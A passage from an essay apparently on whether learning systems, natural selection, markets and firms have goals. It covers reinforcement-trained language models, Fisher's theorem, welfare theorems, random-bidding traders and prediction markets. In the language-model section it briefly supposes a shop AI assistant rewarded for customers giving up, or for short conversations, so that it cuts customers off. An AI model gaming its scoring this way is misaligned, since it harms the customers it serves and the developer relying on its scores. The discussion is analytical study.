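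Butlin's account also differs from the psychologists' devaluation test. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, for food it no longer wants, fails that test. But it learnt to press because of what pressing led to, so it could still count as having a goal on Butlin's account. Butlin says the account isn't meant to capture the difference between habits and goal-directed behaviour in animals.

### Language models with two kinds of training

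Butlin denies that learning to predict text makes a language model an agent, and mentions the usual second stage of training, reinforcement learning, without saying whether that would make the model an agent.

Suppose that in the second stage the model writes a reply, a person scores it, and training makes replies like it more or less likely. If we count the whole reply as one output, the model resembles the slot-machine program, because it makes one choice, gets one score, and has no effect on the next question. But the model writes its reply a word or so at a time, and each word becomes part of what it reads before choosing the next. A reply that begins by listing the possible causes of a fault may end with a better diagnosis, and the score for the diagnosis then makes that opening more likely. If we count each word as an output, the model seems to meet Butlin's condition.

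The case is clearer when developers train a model on longer tasks. A model that learns to repair software may run a test, read the error message and edit the code. The test doesn't repair the code, but it gives the model information that leads to a better repair. If reinforcement learning makes the model run more tests because they lead to better repairs, running a test is an action, even if we count each command as a single output.

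This wouldn't make everything the model does an action. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of their outputs. A shop's AI assistant might write "Dear customer" because many letters in its training text began that way, but ask for a photograph of the damage because asking for one led to higher scores. The developer could check this by comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning. If it rarely asked for photographs before, the scores probably explain why it does now.

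The developer would still not know which effect of asking for photographs had been rewarded in training. The requests may have helped the assistant settle claims correctly, or they may have led many customers to give up, which the developer's scoring rewarded because it counted those cases as closed. The same problem arose with the frog, but here the developer may be able to solve it by retraining the model with a scoring rule that gives no credit when a customer gives up.

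### Whether history is needed at all

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives a language model's internal states functions, much as natural selection gives functions to organs. Training keeps weights that reduce the loss, and the function of those weights is to do what reduced it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in a direction calculated to reduce the loss, but they don't think this difference matters. They seem right, since in both cases the result is there because of its effects. They conclude that language models represent the world, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

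According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière also base what a model's states represent on the model's history. The paper argues against this approach and proposes *deployment functions*, which depend on what people design or use a system to do. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, even if its training only rewarded predicting the next word. The function of each part of the network is whatever it does to help answer them.

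A part can have a function even if the engineers don't know what it does. Roman concrete survives well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so forming those plates was the minerals' function. A part of a network can also fail to perform its function, so the proposal allows for error without appealing to the past. Its main supposed advantage is that it fits what researchers who look inside networks usually want to know, which is how the parts contribute to the tasks people use the network for now.

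But a deployment function, like the purpose of the coin detector that moved to Panama, can change without any change inside the system. Suppose a shop uses an assistant to help customers, but its training rewarded short conversations. Cutting customers off is a failure given the assistant's deployment function, and its training history gives the owner a reason to expect that failure.

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base functions on how an organism keeps itself going in the present. The heart's function is to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on its pumping, and the heart depends on the rest of the body in turn. Barandiaran and Rama think habits can sustain themselves too, because repeating a habit strengthens it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a web of habits that depend on each other can give an animal something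 to maintain besides its body.

They describe a goal as a state that behaviour tends towards, but not every such state is a goal. Otherwise an animal could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. They also require that the animal start the behaviour in relation to the goal, adjust to obstacles or try other means, and respond appropriately to success or failure. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale might look in the fridge and the pantry, then try a shop and finally a café. Blindly repeating a failed attempt doesn't count, so the mouse with the swapped controls would not qualify.

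On this account, Swampman could have goals from his first moments, because his body would already be maintaining itself. A trained network might get around obstacles as well as the person at the party does, but once training has stopped, its weights don't depend on its success. If goals must ultimately serve self-maintenance, even a very resourceful network might have none.

Papineau grants that someone could in principle understand a system entirely from how it works now, but he argues that in practice nobody can work out a complicated mechanism without considering what its parts are for. He compares insisting on the in-principle point to insisting that a watch needn't have a designer, when every real watch has one and understanding how it works requires considering what the designer intended. This is a good reason to study a system's history, but it doesn't show that having a goal consists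 in having that history. The watchmaker's plans may help a repairer find out what a gear does, but the gear would turn the hands just as well if the plans had never existed.

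## Evolution: the goals of selection and of organisms

On the historical account, most inherited behaviour gets its goals from natural selection. Biologists sometimes write as if selection itself had a goal, with "Mother Nature" picking the best designs. They also write as if animals were working out how best to spread their genes. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) treats these as two separate ways of thinking. Veit's *Agential thinking* (2021) reports that Okasha would drop the idea of selection as an agent, because it encourages the mistaken belief that evolution always leads to higher fitness and perfectly adapted organisms. Okasha does defend treating organisms as agents under certain conditions.

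### What Fisher's theorem shows

The best-known argument that selection raises fitness is a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to this *fundamental theorem of natural selection*, the rate of increase in fitness at any time equals the genetic variance in fitness at that time. Variance measures how much individuals differ, so it cannot be negative. The theorem therefore seems to imply that selection can never lower a population's mean fitness.

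But mean fitness can fall, and Fisher had constructed an example of this himself. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher had never been talking about the total change in mean fitness. Price split the total into two parts:

total change = change due to selection + change due to the environment

Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to selection. Fisher also included the climate, other species, and even the population's own mix of genes in the "environment".

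To calculate the selection part, we give each gene an *average effect*, which is roughly how much an individual's fitness would change, on average, if it had one more copy of that gene. Selection makes some genes more common and others rarer. We then work out what this would do to mean fitness if every gene kept its old average effect. For a population with separate generations, Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives the answer as:

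selection part = V / W

V is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that the average effects account for, and W is the mean fitness before the change. The theorem shows that selection increases mean fitness as measured by the standard that applied a moment earlier. Price concluded that, because this standard keeps changing, mean fitness itself is about as likely to fall under selection as to rise.

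### How selection can lower fitness

Suppose that animals meet in random pairs, and that each inherits a tendency either to cooperate or to defect. For simplicity, suppose also that they reproduce by cloning. If two cooperators meet, they have 3 offspring each, and if two defectors meet, they have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. This is a version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard example in game theory.

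If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator has 3x offspring on average, and a defector has 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. Defectors always do better, so they spread. The mean number of offspring is:

x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

This is 3 when everyone cooperates and 1 when everyone defects, and it falls all the way from one to the other.

The table shows one generation of a population that starts with equal numbers of each type. The middle column shows what would happen if each type kept having as many offspring as before.

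| | First generation | Second generation, old standard | Second generation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Offspring per defector | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 2.5 | 1.89 |

Fisher's theorem holds here. Each type's fitness is 0.75 away from the mean, so the variance V is 0.75², or 0.5625. Dividing V by the mean fitness of 2.25 gives 0.25, which equals the rise from 2.25 to 2.5 when each type's fitness is held fixed. But both types now meet fewer cooperators, which lowers mean fitness by 0.61, so overall it falls by 0.36.

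On Price's reading, this loss of 0.61 is due to the environment. Birch objects that selection often causes such changes in the environment. In this example, only the share of cooperators changed in the animals' environment, and selection changed it. Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes what selection does in a constant environment, but Birch replies that in cases like this selection cannot act without changing the environment. *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* defends Fisher's quantity as a simple and robust idea and also applies it to an evolutionary game. Even if the quantity is useful, a process that takes the population from 3 offspring each to 1 is hard to describe as aiming at high mean fitness.

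In some simple models, selection reliably raises mean fitness. Birch mentions models with random mating in which a single gene affects survival and its effects don't depend on how common it is. But the result can fail as soon as two genes interact, because a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it with a different combination of other genes.

### No foresight

The geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a landscape in which height represents mean fitness and selection pushes populations uphill. A population on a low hill may be unable to reach a higher one because a *fitness valley* separates them.

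Suppose two mutations are harmful separately but useful together. For every 100 offspring that ordinary animals leave, animals with only one of the mutations leave 95, and animals with both leave 110. A breeder who knew this would protect the animals with one mutation until the other appeared. Selection tends to remove those animals, although the population might still end up with both mutations by luck.

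Selection cannot favor a harmful mutation for the improvement it would later make possible, whereas DQN, the Atari-playing program, could learn to give up a point now to get ten later. In some of the models Birch discusses, selection even moves a population to a fitness minimum, where any slightly different variant would do better.

### Organisms as maximisers

When only defectors are left in the prisoner's dilemma, mean fitness is as low as it can be. Yet every animal is doing the best it can given what the others do, since a lone cooperator would have no offspring. So selection can produce individuals that maximise their own fitness without maximising the fitness of the population. A review of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that agential thinking about organisms can apply where agential thinking about selection does not.

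Biologists who study behaviour often assume that individuals maximise their fitness. For example, they might say that female rats kill malformed pups because they don't want to waste resources on young that won't survive, or that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that a bee doesn't literally want this, and that "goal" here means the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

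The biologist Alan Grafen tried to give this way of thinking a mathematical basis. In his *Formal Darwinism* project, he took from economics the idea of an *optimisation programme*, a set of options and a quantity to maximise, and used it to connect an organism's success at maximising fitness with what selection would do.

Suppose birds of some species can lay three, four or five eggs, and laying four leads to the most surviving chicks. Grafen proved four links, which apply to this case as follows.

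1. If every bird lays four eggs, selection has no differences to act on, and no other clutch size would spread if it appeared.
2. If every bird lays three, there are again no differences to act on, but laying four would spread if it appeared.
3. If some birds lay three and others four, there are differences to act on, and genes that go along with laying four become more common.
4. If there are no differences to act on and no other clutch size would spread, every bird must already be laying four.

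The original proofs assume that there are no mutations, inheritance is fair, every animal faces the same problem, and an animal's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Grafen later allowed for social behaviour with *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Cases where a trait's success depends on how common it is, as in the prisoner's dilemma, are still difficult.

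Birch objects that we can't tell from these links where a population will settle. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both the sickle-cell gene and the ordinary version in the population. In every generation, some children have the disease and others have no protection, so a population can be stable even though many of its members are far from optimal.

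The reverse can also happen. If everyone in a population had exactly one copy, everyone would be in the best state, but on average a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. Grafen has also pointed out such cases, and Birch concludes that the links do not show that populations settle where individuals maximise their fitness.

The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. For instance, a new mutation might eventually protect people against malaria without causing disease. Birch replies that reaching the final stop requires the right mutations and an environment that stays the same for long enough. Biologists therefore have to establish whether animals maximise their fitness in some respect for particular traits.

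### Genes in conflict

Okasha thinks we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* lack this unity. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, but these males have an X chromosome with genes that prevent any Y-bearing sperm from developing. They produce far fewer working sperm, which is bad for them, but every remaining sperm carries the X chromosome with these genes.

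The male's courtship evolved because it helped males to reproduce, while the loss of his Y-bearing sperm evolved because it helped the X chromosome to spread. A biologist who assumed that both traits served the same goal would misunderstand one of them. Parasites can similarly make an organism's behaviors serve different goals. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat the ant. The fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

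Such conflicts are usually limited, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress them. For example, the process that makes sperm and eggs normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of being passed on. Okasha therefore thinks that calling an organism an agent conveys that its traits' functions fit together, which a list of those functions would not.

Perhaps the killer genes have a goal. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) proposes a rough test for whether something could have one. We imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms pass, and so do honeybee colonies, which beekeepers routinely move. An ordinary gene fails, because a cell will copy it only if it is in the right place among other DNA. The test identifies which things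 might have goals, but not what those goals are.

### Executing adaptations

An organism need not be trying to increase its fitness, even if all of its traits evolved because they increased fitness. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. Our ancestors evolved hunger, sexual desire and affection for their children because these feelings tended to lead to more descendants. People act on these feelings whether or not doing so still leads to more descendants.

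The use of contraception shows that people are not generally trying to leave as many descendants as possible. If they were, couples who could support another child would not use it, and men would compete to donate sperm. Ignorance cannot explain this behavior, because people who use contraception generally know what it does. Similarly, we probably like sweet food because it gave our ancestors energy, but many people choose diet drinks because they taste sweet without supplying much energy.

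The same thing happens in simpler animals. *Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) mentions insects that lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. The behaviour evolved because it got eggs into ponds, but the insects perform it even when it doesn't.

### The dispute over agential thinking

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith warned in 2009 that once we start to think of evolution in terms of little agents with agendas, we find it hard to stop. He called the tendency to see reasons and plots behind every evolutionary outcome "Darwinian paranoia".

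Godfrey-Smith also argued that the metaphor distorts our idea of how evolution works. Selection can occur without anything that lasts for many generations, provided that parents differ in how many offspring they leave and their offspring resemble them. But an agent has to last long enough to achieve its goal or fail, so if evolution is a contest between agents over many generations, the agents must survive that long, at least as copies. Genes meet this condition and individual animals don't, so the metaphor can make genes seem essential to evolution.

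Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith had given no examples of biologists misled by this way of thinking. Dennett was also happy to mix literal and metaphorical talk of agents, because he saw no sharp line between real and "as if" agency. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner 2019) also defends the practice. According to Veit, Gardner accepts that biologists could in principle manage without it, but thinks it helps them make progress.

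Veit tried to supply the missing examples. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* normally lives as separate cells in a liquid. Some mutants produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Then other mutants appear that live in the mat without making glue. Biologists called these mutants "cheats" because they benefit from the mat but eventually cause it to collapse.

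Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that the cheats might instead act as seeds, because they can leave the doomed mat and start new mats. In a later experiment, Rainey and other colleagues compared groups whose life cycle included cheats with groups whose cheats they removed. The groups with cheats became fitter. Veit suspects that the word "cheat" made this possibility harder to see.

This is some evidence for the warning, but we don't know whether biologists would have had the idea sooner with a neutral word. The idea also fits agential thinking quite well if we treat the mat as the agent and the cheats as its means of reproducing. Veit accepts that it is hard to say whether the mistake was to call these cells cheats or to think of them as agents at all.

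Some biologists and philosophers hold a more ambitious view, that all organisms, even bacteria, have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither natural selection nor the organism's internal mechanisms can explain. DiFrisco and Gawne criticise this view by asking how we could tell what the goals were. If a stem cell dies before it becomes a specialised cell, was dying its goal? They think there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains. The other requires a mind that can represent goals, and only some animals have such a mind.

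A defender of agency could drop the claim that agency can't be explained. Freezing is a real change in water even though the behaviour of molecules explains it, and agency might be real in the same way.

DiFrisco and Gawne also claim that we can establish a goal unrelated to fitness only in humans, because we can ask people what they are thinking. This seems too strict. The rats that worked for alcohol pressed their lever less after drinking some, which is good evidence of their goal even though we can't ask them.

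### Applying the three tests

To test whether natural selection has a goal, we first have to propose one. If we predicted that selection would raise mean fitness, we would be wrong in every generation of the prisoner's dilemma. A much better prediction is that the type now leaving the most offspring will become more common. But this almost restates how selection works, so calling it a goal adds little to our predictions, as with the thermostat.

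Selection does better on the causal-influence test. Suppose thick fur helps an animal survive cold winters, but the climate then gets so warm that thick fur becomes a burden. Selection will begin to favour thinner fur. If we bred the animals in a laboratory where fur had no effect on reproduction, selection would stop responding to the temperature. So if we count the evolving population as the system and its typical fur as the decision, the system responds to the effects of its decision, unlike the marble in the bowl.

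Selection responds to the success of some variants compared with others, not to the good of the population. Even if all the animals in the prisoner's dilemma would die out once cooperators fell below a tenth of the population, defectors would spread just as fast until then.

On the historical account, a bird's wings are for flying because selection preserved them for that effect. Selection itself has no goal. It happens wherever inherited differences affect reproduction, and no earlier process of selection or learning kept it going because of its effects.

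The three accounts divide differently over the insects in the car park. "It is looking for water" predicts their behaviour well at a pond but badly near cars, whereas "it is looking for flat, shiny surfaces" might predict it well in both places. To apply the causal-influence test, an experimenter could arrange for eggs to survive only on dull surfaces. An insect that never returns to its eggs could not discover this and would presumably keep choosing shiny ones, although its descendants might evolve to choose differently. By this test, egg survival isn't the individual insect's goal. On the historical account, the behaviour is still directed at water, or perhaps at a safe place for eggs, and an insect that lays on a car bonnet has made a mistake.

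What people pursue can differ even more from what selection favoured. If a couple learnt that their contraceptive pills were faulty, they would probably switch to another method. Both the predictive and causal-influence accounts therefore imply that the couple are trying to avoid pregnancy, even though sexual desire evolved because it led to children. The historical account can imply the same aim, but only if the history includes what they have learnt during their lives.

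## Markets: the goals of prices, traders and firms

Unlike genes, the people in a market want things. A shopper wants a cheap coat and the shopkeeper wants a profit. To find out whether the market has a goal of its own, we need a candidate other than the goals of the people in it. The usual one is some measure of how well off the traders are as a group.

### What an equilibrium maximises

In a *competitive equilibrium*, everyone takes prices as given and does the best they can at those prices, and supply equals demand for every good. According to the *first welfare theorem*, the result is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

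To prove this, suppose a planner could redistribute the same goods so that Alice was better off and nobody was worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Alice's new basket must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least what they had to spend, or they could have bought it and had money left for something extra. So the new baskets must cost more in total than everyone's combined wealth. But they contain the same goods as before, which cost exactly that much, so no such plan exists.

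Pareto optimality would be a very vague goal, because even giving Alice all the goods in the economy is Pareto optimal if she always wants more of everything. Under the stronger assumptions of the second welfare theorem, every Pareto optimal outcome is an equilibrium for some distribution of wealth.

Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, which is a more definite candidate for a market's goal. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the amount one more dollar would raise their utility. An extra dollar usually raises a rich person's utility less, so the rich usually get more weight.

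Goeree (2022), in *The Economy's Potential*, has an example that we can adapt. Alice and Bob divide three peppers and three mushrooms between them. Alice prefers peppers and Bob prefers mushrooms:

Alice's utility: A = ⅔ ln(peppers) + ⅓ ln(mushrooms)

Bob's utility: B = ⅓ ln(peppers) + ⅔ ln(mushrooms)

With utilities like these, an extra dollar raises someone's utility at a rate of 1 divided by their wealth. If Alice has $3 and Bob has $1, the rates are ⅓ and 1, so the weights are 3 and 1. The table shows how the equilibrium changes if someone transfers money from Alice to Bob.

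| Wealth of Alice and Bob | The equilibrium maximises | Alice gets | Bob gets | Price of a pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 and $1 | 3A + B | 2.57 peppers, 1.80 mushrooms | 0.43 peppers, 1.20 mushrooms | 1.40 mushrooms |
| $2 and $2 | 2A + 2B | 2 peppers, 1 mushroom | 1 pepper, 2 mushrooms | 1 mushroom |
| $1 and $3 | A + 3B | 1.20 peppers, 0.43 mushrooms | 1.80 peppers, 2.57 mushrooms | 0.71 mushrooms |

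Goeree also shows that a good's equilibrium price is the rate at which the weighted sum would rise if there were slightly more of that good. In the first row, a pepper costs about $0.78, and extra peppers would raise 3A + B at a rate of about 0.78 per pepper. Prices therefore look rather like the slopes that gradient descent calculates, although the theorem only describes prices at equilibrium and doesn't explain how a market gets there.

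If the market has a goal, a transfer of one dollar changes it. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes the weights as "one dollar one vote". We could say that the market has a single goal, to satisfy people's desires in proportion to their wealth. That works in this example because we know the weights once we know how much money each person has. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) study a similar result for a wider class of utilities, in which the equilibrium maximises a weighted geometric mean of everyone's utilities. The result fails outside that class. Negishi's weights still exist in many of those cases, but they depend on what an extra dollar is worth to each person at the equilibrium. We then have to find the equilibrium before we can state the goal, so the goal is about as informative as the utility function we invented for the twitching creature.

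### No single chooser

Economists often model an economy as if one *representative agent* made all its choices. If this were accurate, we could say that the market has that agent's goal. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that economists should abandon this approach.

A small example shows how a group of sensible people can fail to act like one sensible person. Suppose Alice now owns all three peppers and Bob owns all three mushrooms. Alice only eats two peppers with each mushroom, and Bob only eats two mushrooms with each pepper. If each pepper and each mushroom costs $1, Alice swaps one pepper for one of Bob's mushrooms. Together they want three of each, which matches the supply.

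Now suppose the price of a pepper doubles. This makes Alice richer, and she mainly wants peppers, so the total demand for peppers rises despite the higher price. Her three peppers are worth $6, which would buy 2.4 peppers and 1.2 mushrooms. Bob's $3 would buy 0.75 peppers and 1.5 mushrooms. In total they want 3.15 peppers and 2.7 mushrooms, so there is a shortage of peppers. The equilibrium is unstable because this shortage tends to push the price even higher.

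These choices would also be inconsistent if one person had made them. When everything cost $1, Alice and Bob together chose three peppers and three mushrooms, though they could have afforded 3.15 peppers and 2.7 mushrooms. At the new prices they chose 3.15 peppers and 2.7 mushrooms, though they could have afforded three of each.

Three economists proved the *Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem* in the 1970s. It concerns how excess demand, the amount of each good that people want beyond what is available, depends on prices. If every consumer behaves as textbooks assume, total excess demand has three properties.

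1. It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
2. The value of all the shortages equals the value of all the surpluses.
3. Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

According to the theorem, there are essentially no others. For any pattern with these properties, we can invent a population of textbook consumers that would produce it, at least when no price is too close to zero. An economy might therefore have many equilibria, or prices that never settle at any of them. Kirman and Koch showed that this remains true even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

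A representative agent may be a bad guide to what people want even when it would make the same choices as the group. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers one situation to another while every person it represents prefers the second. A representative agent can also stop making the same choices as the group after a new policy, such as a rule on borrowing to buy shares that affects only some investors.

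A representative agent does exist in some cases, such as when everyone has the same tastes and the rich and poor divide their spending between goods in the same way. But economists usually want the representative to have the same kind of utility function as the people it represents. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, proved that when people consume their own goods, this is possible only if utility rises in a straight line with consumption, which rules out logarithmic utilities like those in the first example.

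None of this shows that real markets are usually disorderly. Kirman reports Jean-Michel Grandmont's result that total demand can be orderly if people's tastes differ enough, even if they don't maximise anything and merely stay within their budgets. So orderly demand wouldn't show that either the market or the people in it were maximising anything.

### Traders who bid at random

An experiment with computer programs supported a similar conclusion about efficiency. In a *double auction*, buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. People who trade this way in laboratories usually reach the equilibrium price quickly. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people with programs that bid at random.

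Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that students in his course on computer trading wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the item was worth to that buyer. A seller asked for a random amount between the item's cost and $200. The program had no memory and did not learn, but it could never offer to trade at a loss.

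Six buyers and six sellers used this program. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices moved near that range, though they varied more than when the students traded. The market was about 99% efficient, almost the same as with the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none.

Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose an item is worth $100 to one buyer and $60 to another, and it costs one seller $40 and another $80. The largest possible gain is $60, when the $100 buyer buys from the $40 seller and the other two don't trade. If the $60 buyer buys from the $40 seller first, and the $100 buyer has to buy from the $80 seller, each trade gains $20. The total is then $40 out of a possible $60, so efficiency is 67%.

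Random bidding makes the better result more likely. The first buyer bids anything up to $100 and the second anything up to $60, so the first buyer bids higher 70% of the time. In a simple mathematical model, Sunder found that expected efficiency never falls below about 80%, no matter how many traders would ideally not trade at all.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the rules of the auction, which they took to include a budget limit for each trader. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a budget limits buyers to the money they have, not to what the item is worth to them. To enforce the simulation's limit, a real exchange would have to ask buyers how much they valued the goods and confiscate any money they had beyond that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore consider the limit a rule of behaviour, under which traders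 never accept a loss. Without this rule, the random traders do not reach efficient outcomes.

They also deny that the prices converged. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, compared with 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs that learnt which offers others would accept. LiCalzi and colleagues (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, replicated the original results but found that they depended on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

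These criticisms undermine the claim that traders' behaviour hardly matters. But none of the programs tried to maximise the total gains of all twelve traders, which is very different from refusing to lose money. High efficiency is therefore poor evidence that anything in a market aims at efficiency.

### A price that works like a belief

Markets can also produce something like a belief that none of the traders holds. A *prediction market* sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. A *Kelly bettor* stakes the share of their wealth that would make it grow fastest in the long run. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that if every trader is a Kelly bettor, the equilibrium price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

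Suppose two bettors have $50 each. Anna thinks the event has a probability of 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.4.

1. **Set the price.** Their wealth is equal, so the price is halfway between their beliefs, at 0.6.
2. **Place the bets.** Anna stakes (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or half, of her money. Her $25 buys 41.67 contracts. Ben stakes (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or a third, of his. His $16.67 buys the same number of contracts on the other side, at 40 cents each.
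3. **Pay the winner.** The event happens. Anna now has $66.67 and Ben has $33.33.
4. **Set the next price.** If another event of the same kind is coming and neither has changed their mind, the price is ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.4, or about 0.667.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If we start with equal confidence in Anna's and Ben's opinions, then after the event our confidence in Anna's should be 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or ⅔, which is her new share of the money. If the event had not happened, Ben would have ended up with $75 and the price would have fallen to 0.5, which also matches Bayes' rule.

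Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth almost perfectly matched what Bayes' rule would give, so the market as a whole had learnt even though no individual bettor had.

How well the market learns depends on how traders bet. When the simulated traders staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price still swung with recent results after 150 rounds. Even if the price were a perfect belief, it wouldn't be a goal. A price of 0.9 for rain tomorrow may lead a farmer to cover the hay, but the market does nothing to cause or prevent the rain.

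### Markets as committees

If a system's preferences are circular, someone can exploit it by charging a small fee for each swap until it has nothing left. Many people have inferred that any system that can't be exploited must be maximising some utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that markets are a counterexample.

The table of Alice's and Bob's wealth shows why. Suppose an outsider offers to swap small amounts of peppers and mushrooms one for one. When Alice has $3 and Bob has $1, a pepper is worth 1.4 mushrooms, so they will give up mushrooms for peppers but not the reverse. When Bob has the $3, they will only give up peppers for mushrooms. In both cases they own three of each in total, so no utility function over these totals can explain which swaps they accept. Their choices also depend on how the money is divided between them, which Wentworth calls the market's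 hidden state.

On this view, a market is like a committee in which each member can veto any change. It can't be exploited, because it never accepts a trade that makes a member worse off, but it may have no preference between two outcomes that its members rank differently.

Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, replied that the market's preferences may depend on who gets what, not only on totals. In the dialogue, Wentworth answers that such a market would still turn down free goods. Suppose an outsider offers two trades. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would give Alice two extra peppers and leave Bob's holdings unchanged. Soares thinks competent traders would accept both,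 and Alice would then give Bob one of the peppers.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell accepted this argument and worked out a version of it. In their example, John and David share a pizza and are occasionally offered a swap for another. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is John's last choice and David's first. John therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agreed to drop these vetoes, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

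The agreement has to be balanced, or they might end up with anchovy much more often, which would be bad for John. They can avoid this by dropping each veto only with a certain probability, chosen so that they get anchovy as often as before. Then the only change is that they get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Once they have made every agreement of this kind, the pair will act as if they had a single utility function.

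This shows what traders have reason to do if they can bargain successfully, enforce any contract and agree about which offers are likely. In real markets, contracts cost money, people disagree about the future, and many of the people affected are not there to sign. *Why Not Subagents?* jokes that anyone who thinks a market lacks a representative agent should be getting rich by arranging the missing contracts, but arranging them may cost more than it gains.

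Engineers can also put a market inside an agent. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes reinforcement-learning agents that choose their actions through an internal market of sub-agents. If the designers let sub-agents profit only by helping the whole agent get reward, the market could serve a goal that none of the sub-agents had.

### Firms

A firm more plausibly has a goal than a market does, because it often has a budget, written targets and a board that can change its plans. But a firm may look as if it is pursuing profit when it isn't. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition would favour profitable firms even if they all chose their methods at random. He compared them to travellers who leave Chicago by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still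 driving, and an economist who knew which road had petrol could predict this without assuming that any driver knew.

Milton Friedman used a similar idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with complicated formulas, though he hasn't. Friedman thought we could likewise predict what firms will do by treating them as if they had calculated the most profitable choice, because firms that stray too far from it tend to go out of business.

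However, Alchian's argument supports a weaker claim than Friedman's assumption. A firm can survive without making the largest possible profit, as long as it doesn't run out of money. If all its rivals are badly run, or it has no rivals, it can survive years of poor choices.

Some firms have aims, rather than only acting as if they did. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that represent its aims, and the ability to act on both. They also explain why a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

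Suppose a board of three will launch a product only if it is affordable and there is demand for it.

| | Affordable? | Demand? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

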